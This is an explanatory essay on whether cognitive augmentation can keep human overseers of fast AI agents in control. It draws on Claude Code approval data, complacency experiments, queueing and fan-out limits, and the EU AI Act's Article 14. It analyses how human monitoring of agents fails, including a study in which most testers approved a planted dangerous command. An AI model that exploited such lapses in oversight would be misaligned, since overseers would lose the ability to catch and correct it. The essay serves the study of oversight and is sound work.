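# Can cognitive augmentation keep human overseers meaningfully in the loop of fast AI?

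## What would it mean for a person to stay meaningfully in the loop?

Human oversight of AI means watching an AI system and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. A radiologist does this when she checks an image-reading program's findings, and so does an engineer who supervises programs that write code. Oversight gets harder as the systems act faster and in greater numbers. One proposed remedy is cognitive augmentation, technology that extends or supports a person's attention, memory or judgement while they work. It ranges from dashboards that summarise a system's recent actions to sensors that use brain activity to estimate whether the overseer is still paying attention. Whether such tools can keep a person in charge of a fast system depends on what being in charge requires.

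For example, Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, runs AI agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, editing files, running tests and fixing what fails. Until August 2026, the tool by default stopped an agent before each command and waited for the user's approval. An engineer running three agents therefore faced three streams of requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. To find out how closely people read them, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

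The figure may understate the care that engineers take with their own systems, because Anthropic was arguing for the classifier as its new default and the testers had no project of their own to lose. It is still very low, even though every tester was in the loop, and it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. That pattern fits complacency, the habit of checking a mostly reliable system too seldom.

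### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until that person approves it. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can intervene. A person is out of the loop when the system acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect.

These positions describe actions more than people. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, occupies all three, by his own account in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories on Anthropic's own site. Most of the time he is on the loop, running three or four agents in parallel with the classifier in place of the prompts and checking in when he needs to. He is in the loop when an agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, because he turns the prompts back on and reads each review before it goes out. He was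 out of the loop for the individual steps of an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., although he could still accept or reject the three proposed code changes he found in the morning.

People seem to drift from the first position to the second as they gain experience. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's usage data, new users run about 20% of sessions on full automatic approval, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. Interruptions also rise, from about 5% of work steps to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or had safer work, from the start.

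This kind of work is called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and watches while a machine acts. Human-factors researchers had studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before anyone supervised a coding agent. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, divide supervising coding agents into coordination (splitting the work, keeping agents out of each other's files) and monitoring (noticing which agent has finished, stalled or needs an answer). They interviewed 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel, eight of whom usually ran three at once. The developers failed to notice stalled agents, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to resume work after an interruption.

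### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers describe a supervisor's state with two quantities. Mental workload is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up at a given moment. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An overloaded person often loses track of the situation, but people can also lose track when their workload is manageable, or keep track when it is too high.

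How busy an overseer is doesn't show how well she understands what the AI is doing. An engineer who clicks through approval prompts, taking a second over each, has a low workload but could not tell a colleague what the agent is doing to the database. A sensor could show that she is relaxed, but not whether she understands the agent's work. Another engineer reads everything her three agents produce and knows what each has done and will try next, but she has no capacity left when one of them proposes a redesign that needs twenty minutes of thought.

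Fixing both quantities does not give the supervisor control, either. Long and colleagues built a planning screen, a log and a dashboard to sit alongside existing coding tools, and had 16 developers do matched tasks with and without them. With the tools, the developers finished 63% more tickets (small units of programming work) in the same time, and reported less effort in tracking the agents and better awareness. Their sense of control and their sense of having redirected an agent successfully did not significantly improve. A null result from 16 people in short tasks is weak evidence that no effect exists, but Long and colleagues draw a plausible explanation from their interviews: an overview of progress shows that an agent needs attention, but steering it takes details of the code that the overview leaves out. The developers also ran, on average, one more agent at peak when they had the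 tools, so they probably used some of the effort they saved to supervise more work.

### A four-part test

Oversight is meaningful when the overseer has four things and uses them:

1. Time. The gap between the first sign of a problem and the point where the damage is done is long enough to judge and act in.
2. Information. The facts on which the decision turns actually reach the overseer.
3. Understanding. The overseer can tell what those facts mean, and knows what the system can and cannot do.
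4. Power. A refusal or a correction changes what happens.

The approval prompt does well on two of these. The agent waits as long as the user likes, and a refusal stops the command. The prompt does less well on information, because the user sees a command but may not see what it will affect. Yet most testers in Anthropic's study approved commands that were clearly dangerous from their text alone, which is why the definition needs the words "and uses them". The same users reject 39% of an agent's plans for whole tasks, but 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but people evidently can exercise judgement over an agent when they are asked about decisions at a level where they have an opinion.

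Overseers can also simply lack time. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student test answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. They often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating, even though they had the sample solutions, the expertise and the authority to correct a grade.

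### Meaningful human control

The philosophical basis for such a test comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats took up "meaningful human control", the principle that humans should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the phrase precisely. They first argue that a person can be in the loop without having control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on lacks the information and the options to control anything. Having a causal influence on the machine is not enough either, because someone who can stop it may be unable to respond sensibly under the circumstances, or may misjudge what it can do.

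Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt their own account from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions from this.

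The first condition is tracking. The behaviour of the whole system, including its operators and interfaces, has to depend on the relevant moral reasons of the humans involved and on the relevant facts, so that it would have been different if those had been relevantly different. Their example is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf pictures. It sorted new pictures of the same kind correctly, but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A person who approves every command has the same defect, because she is right when the command is safe but would also have approved a dangerous one. Anthropic's experiment comes close to testing this condition directly by changing the command and checking whether the answer changes, which it did not for 86% of the testers.

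The second condition, tracing, requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system. Tracing can lead to an earlier decision. A drunk driver, for example, is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Aviation offers a closer parallel to AI oversight. In a split-second emergency, pilots by default defer to automatic collision avoidance, so nobody expects them to exercise judgement then. But they must check beforehand, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and a pilot who skips the check can be responsible for a collision. By the same reasoning, an engineer who starts a tenth agent, knowing that she cannot follow three, can be responsible for what later goes wrong because of that decision.

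This account is broader than the four-part test, because a system can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the reasons of its designers or of legislators, even if the operator on duty has little say. So when an overseer fails the test at the moment of action, humans may still have control through whoever set the system's limits earlier. Under Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a decision is not a person's own if it results from psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion or strong nudging, so an augmentation tool that steers an overseer's attention must not influence them in these ways.

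Recent practical work on oversight arrives at similar conditions. Faas and colleagues summarise an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective if and only if four requirements hold: causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk), self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the fourth item of the test above, and epistemic access covers the second and third. Self-control means that the overseer is not, for instance, exhausted or drunk, and fitting intentions mean that she wants to do the job properly. Both concern whether she uses the power and knowledge she has. The list does not include time as a separate requirement, but an overseer of a fast system can have too little time even when everything else is in order, as happened in the grading exercise.

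Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by its results instead. They consider it effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Both approaches are needed, because a count of harms shows that oversight failed but not which condition was missing, and an overseer can meet every condition on paper and still miss the error. Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from slower layers, in which developers monitor aggregate behaviour and retrain the system, or compliance officers enforce rules. Much of the case for augmentation concerns the real-time layer, where a delay of seconds matters.

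### What Article 14 requires

The European Union has put a version of these conditions into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, a category that includes certain uses listed in the Act's Annex III (biometric identification and the administration of justice are among them) and AI in some regulated products. An agent that writes ordinary business software is not on the list. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, such systems must have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

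- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation in place of one's own search and judgement;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

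For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

The article covers information, understanding and power, but does not explicitly cover time. A time requirement can be read into the word "effectively", or into the requirement that oversight measures be commensurate with the system's autonomy. But the article sets no interval, and a stop button satisfies the literal wording of the last item even if the harm takes half a second. The item on automation bias is also modest, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, also objects that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems, and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

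Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. It was originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay is that the standards bodies twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would spell out compliance, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

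### Four kinds of augmentation

Cognitive-state gauges combine a sensor with an algorithm to estimate workload or attention from bodily signals, such as EEG (voltage at the scalp) and fNIRS (blood oxygen in the brain, measured with light through the scalp). Adaptive automation takes on more or less of a task depending on the operator's state, performance or situation. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded this idea on a large scale in the 2000s. Decision aids are software that filters, ranks, summarises, explains or criticises what the overseer has to judge. Long and colleagues' dashboard is one example. Brain–computer interfaces turn brain activity into a command or, in their passive form, into information about the user's state.

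A gauge can show that an overseer is in no condition to use her time and information, adaptive automation can free some of her capacity, and a decision aid can improve what she knows. A brain–computer interface might save a fraction of a second between her decision and the command. None of these gives her power that the system's designers or her employer have withheld. The classifier that blocked 89% of the dangerous commands is different from all four because it does the approving itself. Any aid to a human approver has to be worth its cost compared with using such a classifier instead.

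## How far can a system outrun the person supervising it?

A person can fall behind an AI system in three ways. In a latency gap, the harm comes before she can respond. In a throughput gap, she could handle any one decision in time, but the system makes more decisions than she can review. In a comprehension gap, a single decision takes too long to understand, even if nothing else is waiting. A remedy for one gap can be useless against another. Hiring a second reviewer roughly doubles the number of decisions that people can check, but it doesn't help if a deletion takes half a second, or if neither reviewer can follow the work.

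### Latency

An overseer who has to intervene must notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do and act. She can prevent the harm only if

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

where t(harm) runs from the first visible sign of trouble to the moment when the damage becomes irreversible. The plain sum is a simplification, because people often start to act before they have finished understanding.

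Research on automated driving offers some of the best measurements of how quickly a person can take over from an automated system. In a typical simulator experiment, the car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game, until an alarm warns of an obstacle ahead. Researchers then time the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies of such takeovers in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average was a little under three seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from about 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent or when they had already practised a takeover, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

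People take longer to resume control when there is no emergency. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take over at their own pace. The median time was about 4.6 seconds, or about 6 seconds when they had been reading, and the slowest response took more than 25 seconds. A system that allows only the median time would give half the drivers too little.

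These studies time the driver's action, which can come well before she understands the traffic. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. Accuracy in placing the cars levelled off with scenes of 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy in judging speeds was still improving at 20. A driver who takes over in three seconds is therefore mostly noticing and acting, with little of the understanding that meaningful oversight requires. Time pressure can also make decisions less accurate. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), describes an experiment in which hurried aeroplane pilots decided faster but made more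 mistakes, because they relied on the most prominent cues and ignored others.

Supervisors of software agents probably need longer than drivers to understand what is happening. A driver looks up and sees the obstacle, but an engineer who returns to an agent sees the end of a log and has to work out what led to it. The agent may need only milliseconds to delete a folder, so an engineer on the loop cannot stop that command after seeing it start.

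The ten-level scale of automation that Chen and colleagues reproduce includes two ways to give an overseer more time. Level 5 puts the operator in the loop and closes the latency gap by making the machine wait. At level 6, the computer gives the operator a limited time to veto an action, then goes ahead. That window protects anyone only if it is longer than the overseer's total delay. Ten seconds might be enough to stop an agent from emailing the wrong customer if she is already looking at the draft, but not if she is reading another agent's code. When even a short window is impossible, the system itself has to trigger the pause, as stock exchanges do with automatic trading halts.

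### The central bottleneck

An overseer with several agents also slows down because a decision about one agent delays her decision about the next. The psychologist Harold Pashler reviewed the evidence for this in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In the standard experiment, a person responds to two signals in quick succession, for instance by saying whether a tone is high or low and then pressing a key to identify a letter. The closer together the signals come, the longer the second response takes. Pashler argues that this happens because people can choose only one response at a time, although they can perceive one signal while dealing with another.

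Suppose that A is the time needed to perceive a signal, B the time to choose a response and C the time to carry it out, and that the second signal arrives d after the first. The second response then takes

RT₂ = max(A₁ + B₁ − d, A₂) + B₂ + C₂

If perceiving a signal takes 150 milliseconds, choosing a response takes 200 and carrying it out takes 100, a response to one signal alone takes 450 milliseconds. When two signals arrive together, the second choice cannot begin until the first ends at 350 milliseconds, so the second response takes 650. If the second signal arrives 200 milliseconds after the first, the first choice ends just as the second is ready to begin, and the second response takes 450 milliseconds from its own signal.

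The formula implies that a brighter alarm will do little for an overseer who is halfway through another decision, unless she abandons that decision to deal with it. Suppose a clearer display cuts the time needed to perceive the second signal from 150 milliseconds to 50. If both signals arrive at once, the second response still takes 650 milliseconds, because the person perceives the signal sooner but then waits longer for the first decision to finish. Pashler and others found that making the second signal fainter slowed people's responses much less when the two signals came close together, as the theory predicts.

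The effect also occurs outside letter-and-tone tasks. In *Central Interference in Driving*, Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) found that people in a simulator were slower to brake for the car ahead when its brake lights came on close in time to a simple counting task.

Psychologists disagree about whether the bottleneck is a fixed feature of the mind. In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher and colleagues reported that some people, after practice, performed two simple tasks together with almost no delay. But they had practised the same few signals and responses many times, whereas an agent's requests differ each time, so an overseer is less likely to escape the bottleneck. A larger uncertainty is whether the same mechanism applies to a judgement that takes most of a minute, since the experiments measured delays of a fraction of a second in very simple choices.

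### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the biologists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated the speed of human behaviour. They surveyed tasks as different as typing, movement, perception and memory, and arrived at about 10 bits a second for all of them. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain–computer interfaces, explains that this rate measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes per second. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. A very fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses take in about a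 billion bits a second.

The main objection is that the number depends on what one counts. Neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski argue in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second* (2025) that it leaves out the unconscious processing that continuously controls the body. A typist's brain, for example, also keeps her upright and adjusts the force of every finger. This is a good objection if the number is meant to describe the whole brain, but a weaker one if it is meant to describe deliberate choice, which is what an overseer contributes.

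The estimate is also hard to apply to oversight. A decision to approve or refuse carries at most one bit, so a person working at 10 bits a second could rule on ten commands every second, which nobody can do responsibly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, so their answers are predictable and carry only about 0.2 bits each. An engineer who thinks for 45 seconds before each answer produces about 0.004 bits a second, thousands of times less than a typist. She spends almost all of that time working out the answer, so a faster way of expressing it would save her almost nothing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* raises a similar doubt about brain–computer interfaces with higher data rates, since the person still has to work out what to express next.

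### Throughput

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple test for whether a reviewer can keep up. Her utilisation ρ is

ρ = λs

where λ is the number of requests that arrive per unit of time and s is the average time she needs to review one. If ρ is below 1, she has some time to spare. If it is above 1, requests arrive faster than she can deal with them and the backlog grows for as long as this continues.

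Suppose an engineer supervises 20 agents, each of which sends her 6 requests an hour, and each review takes 45 seconds. She receives 120 requests an hour and can review 80, so ρ is 1.5. After an eight-hour day she has 320 requests left over, which would take her four more hours to review. If a decision aid summarises each request well enough to cut the review to 20 seconds, she can review 180 an hour and ρ falls to 0.67. But if her employer responds by doubling the number of agents, ρ rises to 1.33 and she is overloaded again.

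| Arrangement | Requests per hour | Reviews possible per hour | ρ | Growth of backlog per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 agents, 45-second reviews | 120 | 80 | 1.5 | 40 requests |
| 20 agents, 20-second reviews | 120 | 180 | 0.67 | none |
| 40 agents, 20-second reviews | 240 | 180 | 1.33 | 60 requests |

With 40 agents, the number of unanswered requests grows faster than it did before she had the aid, although she now clears each one in less time. A second reviewer without the aid would have brought the original ρ down to 0.75, so an employer could get most of the same benefit by hiring someone.

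The example assumes that the averages hold steady, that the engineer reviews requests without breaks or other duties, and that she loses no time switching between agents. Dropping any of these assumptions generally makes her position worse. Even when ρ is below 1 and she is not formally overloaded, requests that arrive in clusters have to wait. If requests arrive at random and review times vary widely (exponentially, in the standard textbook model), the average wait before a review begins is ρs/(1 − ρ). With 20 agents and 20-second reviews, the wait is 40 seconds. With 27 agents, ρ is 0.9 and the wait is three minutes.

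The example also assumes that agents keep working after they send a request. If every agent stops until it gets an answer, the backlog can never exceed 20 requests, but agents sit idle. The engineer still answers 80 requests an hour, so each agent gets four answers an hour when it could have used six, and spends more than a third of its time waiting or under review. Making agents wait is safer, but the lost time gives everyone involved a reason to turn the approvals off.

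A low ρ doesn't prove that oversight is good, either. An engineer who clicks through the original 20 agents' requests in two seconds each has a utilisation of 0.07, because s measures how long she spends on a request, not how long a proper review would take.

### How many agents can one person run?

Researchers in robotics approached the same limit from the machine's side. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), used two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it before she can leave it alone again. The number of robots that one person can run, which they called fan-out, is roughly

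fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

While one robot works unattended, the person can serve the others in turn. In the example above, an agent sends a request every ten minutes and each review takes 45 seconds, which leaves a neglect time of 555 seconds. Fan-out is 1 + 555/45, or about 13 agents, which is also the number at which ρ reaches 1. The aid that cuts the review to 20 seconds raises fan-out to about 29.

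Observed limits are similar for some tasks. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people redirected missiles in flight while answering occasional messages. They could handle up to 16 missiles before their performance fell, and studies of air traffic controllers found a limit of about 17 aircraft. Other studies, of unmanned aircraft, found lower limits, which often fell further as operators had to do more by hand.

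The simple formula tends to overestimate how many agents one person can supervise because it leaves out the time agents spend waiting for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a drone waits while the operator reorients herself, deals with other drones or fails to notice that it needs attention. In their simulation, this cut the predicted number of drones an operator could control by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness caused most of the waiting. A reduction of that size would cut the 13 agents above to about four. Most of the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed ran three. The tasks differ too much for this similarity to prove anything, but it suggests that people run fewer agents than a formula based on review time alone would allow.

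Neglect time varies widely between tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports usage data in which Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds without human intervention. The longest 0.1% of work steps grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If attending to an agent always took 45 seconds, the median would allow a fan-out of 2 and the longest runs would allow more than 60. But an agent leaves much more to check after 45 minutes than after 45 seconds, so longer neglect time usually means longer interaction time, unless the overseer checks a smaller share of the work.

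### What happened at Anthropic

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study Anthropic published about its own staff, found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The agents' hours had overtaken the employees' only in March, according to a *Fortune* article on the study, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

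Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) gives the breakdown, which assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute. A week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, though a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of her agents' output, with no time to think about it. Much of the output is presumably routine and needs no reader, but a person or program still has to decide which parts matter enough to read.

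The agents make that choice harder because they don't signal urgency well. An engineer from the study, whom Hochstein quotes, compared them to children who raise the alarm as loudly over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. When every request looks equally urgent, the reviewer has to open each one to find out which should have come first.

Employees have responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents or having one agent triage other agents' requests. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein reports that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. The 22% is a share of sessions, though these figures are often described as shares of working time. Sessions spent managing agents may be shorter or longer than others.

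The study also found that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a human. This confirms that the agents are faster than the people but doesn't show that the people are overloaded, because agents also wait while users are at lunch or in a meeting. Anthropic sells these agents and has an interest in presenting human attention as what limits them. Its staff also use agents far more than most people do, so the figures show what heavy use can lead to and may not apply to an ordinary company.

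### Comprehension

Review time depends on how much the agent has done since the last review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take 12 hours. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, but someone who wants to understand the code still has to read all of it. One employee described days when everything breaks and they no longer know what they have been doing in recent weeks.

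OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, is a far more extreme case. The company's agents proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start, which had been a famous open question. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that roughly 10,000 agents were involved and that the work took about 88 hours. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) adds that the 88 hours run from the launch of the first agents. The company moved many others from different problems along the way, so not all of them worked for the full period.

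The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments) on this problem. The messages averaged more than eight a second over 88 hours, so a person who spent one second on each would have had a utilisation above 8. One person reading without sleep would need more than 700 years to read the whole output, assuming the Anthropic study's reading speed and its ratio of three words to every four tokens.

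OpenAI's staff did not try to follow the agents' work. They chose the problems, gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, and moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a smaller group had solved a related problem. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. These decisions changed what the system did, but they were about where to direct thousands of agents. The staff saw the agents' reasoning mostly through an AI-made summary.

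Once the proof arrived, latency and throughput no longer mattered, because there was only one result to examine and no deadline. An AI system took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. This settled whether the proof was correct but didn't explain why it worked. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the Toughest Math Problems* that more than two weeks after the result, mathematicians were still trying to understand the nearly incomprehensible argument. Mathematics is a favourable case, because a proof checker can establish whether a proof is correct even if nobody understands it. No such checker exists for whether a hospital should adopt an agent's new staffing plan.

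Cutting the work into smaller pieces does not necessarily help. A reviewer can understand every command in a long series and still miss their combined effect. Larger decisions take longer to understand, but there are fewer of them, and people seem to engage with them more, as they do with Claude Code's plans. How often a system should ask for review is therefore a trade-off between throughput and comprehension, and oversight can suffer if it asks too often or too rarely.

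### What augmentation could change

An alert or a sensor that detects when the overseer's attention wanders could shorten the time to notice, and a good summary could shorten the time to understand. A brain–computer interface could at best shorten the time to act, which is usually the smallest part of the total delay for someone supervising software. No aid to the overseer can extend the time to harm. Only the people who design or run the system can do that, by adding a delay or making actions reversible.

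An aid is useful for the central bottleneck if it shortens B, the time to choose. An aid that narrows ten options to two may shorten B, whereas one that only makes signals easier to see mostly moves the wait to a later stage.

In the utilisation formula, decision aids reduce s. λ falls when adaptive automation takes over some requests during busy periods, a classifier approves the harmless ones, or a rule sends the reviewer only a sample, but nobody then reviews the requests that don't reach her. Reducing s helps only if she catches as many errors in 20 seconds as she did in 45.

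The same aids shorten interaction time in the fan-out formula, and tools that help people resume an interrupted task shorten the waiting time that Cummings and Mitchell added to it. Neglect time depends mainly on how reliable the agent is. The overseer or her employer chooses the number of agents, and an aid can lead them to choose too many by making more seem manageable. To keep up with 40 agents in the worked example, the engineer would have to finish each review in under 15 seconds.

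## Why do people stop noticing the errors of a system that usually works?

An overseer can approve an error that is visible on her screen. In Anthropic's study, 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Psychologists have studied such lapses for decades and distinguish the vigilance decrement, automation complacency and automation bias by what the person does wrong.

A hospital pharmacist who supervises software that screens prescriptions for dangerous doses may miss its errors for three reasons. After an uneventful hour, she may look straight at a faulty prescription and fail to register the error. This is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them. On a busier day, she may stop opening the prescriptions that the software has passed and miss errors she would have seen if she had looked. This is complacency. The third reason,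 automation bias, affects how she uses the software's advice. If she enters a dose it recommends even though the chart shows that the patient is a small child, she makes an error of commission. If she lets a bad dose through because the software raised no warning, she makes an error of omission, which can be hard to tell apart from complacency.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from early vigilance experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

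Supervisors of AI agents usually handle several streams of requests, often alongside their own work, so they are at greater risk of complacency and automation bias.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The classic demonstration of complacency used a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks at once. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window, switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, the software usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault in four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and the green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

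Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For some participants the software always caught 14 of them (87.5%), for others it always caught 9 (56.25%), and for the rest it alternated between the two from block to block. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

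In the first block, people whose system had constant reliability and people whose system alternated between high and low reliability did not differ significantly in how many of the system's missed faults they caught. The alternating group caught significantly more in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Both groups had caught most faults when they did all three tasks by hand, so the difference did not come from ability.

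As long as reliability was constant, its level made no significant difference to how well people monitored the software. People whose software missed seven faults in each block did no better than people whose software missed two. In the last two blocks the software was off, so participants had to catch all 16 faults themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up with the others.

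*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people with three tasks were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. People who had only the gauges to watch caught the failures very efficiently in both conditions. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and people with three tasks missed them because their attention was elsewhere.

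An employer who measured only the share of faults corrected would barely notice this problem. If the software catches 14 of 16 faults, it corrects 87.5% of them without the operator's help, and an operator who catches one of the other two raises the total to about 94%. Her inattention leaves many faults uncorrected only when the software stops working.

The researchers explained the effect of constant reliability with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a view of a device when they first use it, and don't reconsider it while the device keeps behaving the same way. That view never settles when the software's reliability changes every ten minutes. Practice with failures doesn't explain why the alternating group monitored better, because the people whose software always missed seven faults had even more practice and monitored badly.

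One way to break up the routine is to hand the task back to the person from time to time, which is a form of adaptive automation. This is more practical than making a warning system less reliable every ten minutes to keep pilots alert. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting the computer.

### Central displays and rare failures

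People can have a display in the middle of their view and still attend to something else. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA report (Prinzel, 2002), describes a 1997 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People still monitored poorly when the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5%, and well when it varied. Their poor monitoring is therefore unlikely to be due only to gauges being placed away from the tasks that occupied their eyes. A more prominent dashboard probably wouldn't be enough to cure complacency.

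Another objection is that the software missed two faults every ten minutes, far more than a pilot would tolerate in a real aircraft. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency would also limit performance with systems that are at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this.

An earlier experiment with rarer failures found no complacency. Prinzel reports that Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people direct simulated air traffic for two hours with an aid that warned of possible collisions and failed twice, once early and once late. Participants responded faster to the late failure than to the early one, the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. Parasuraman and his colleagues attributed this to the short session and to participants having only one task. The single task is the better explanation, because participants in Parasuraman's experiment also monitored well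 when they had nothing else to do. The short session is not a convincing one, because those participants became complacent within 20 minutes.

Anthropic's study is closer to the conditions of modern oversight, because each tester encountered one dangerous command among many harmless ones while working on a coding task. Few caught it, which suggests that people with other work to do become complacent even when failures are rare.

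### Attention, experience and training

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, combined complacency and automation bias in one model. They argue that in both cases the person gives too little attention to information that would reveal the automation's mistake. For example, a complacent pharmacist never opens the prescription, while a biased one has the patient's chart in view but doesn't weigh it against the recommended dose.

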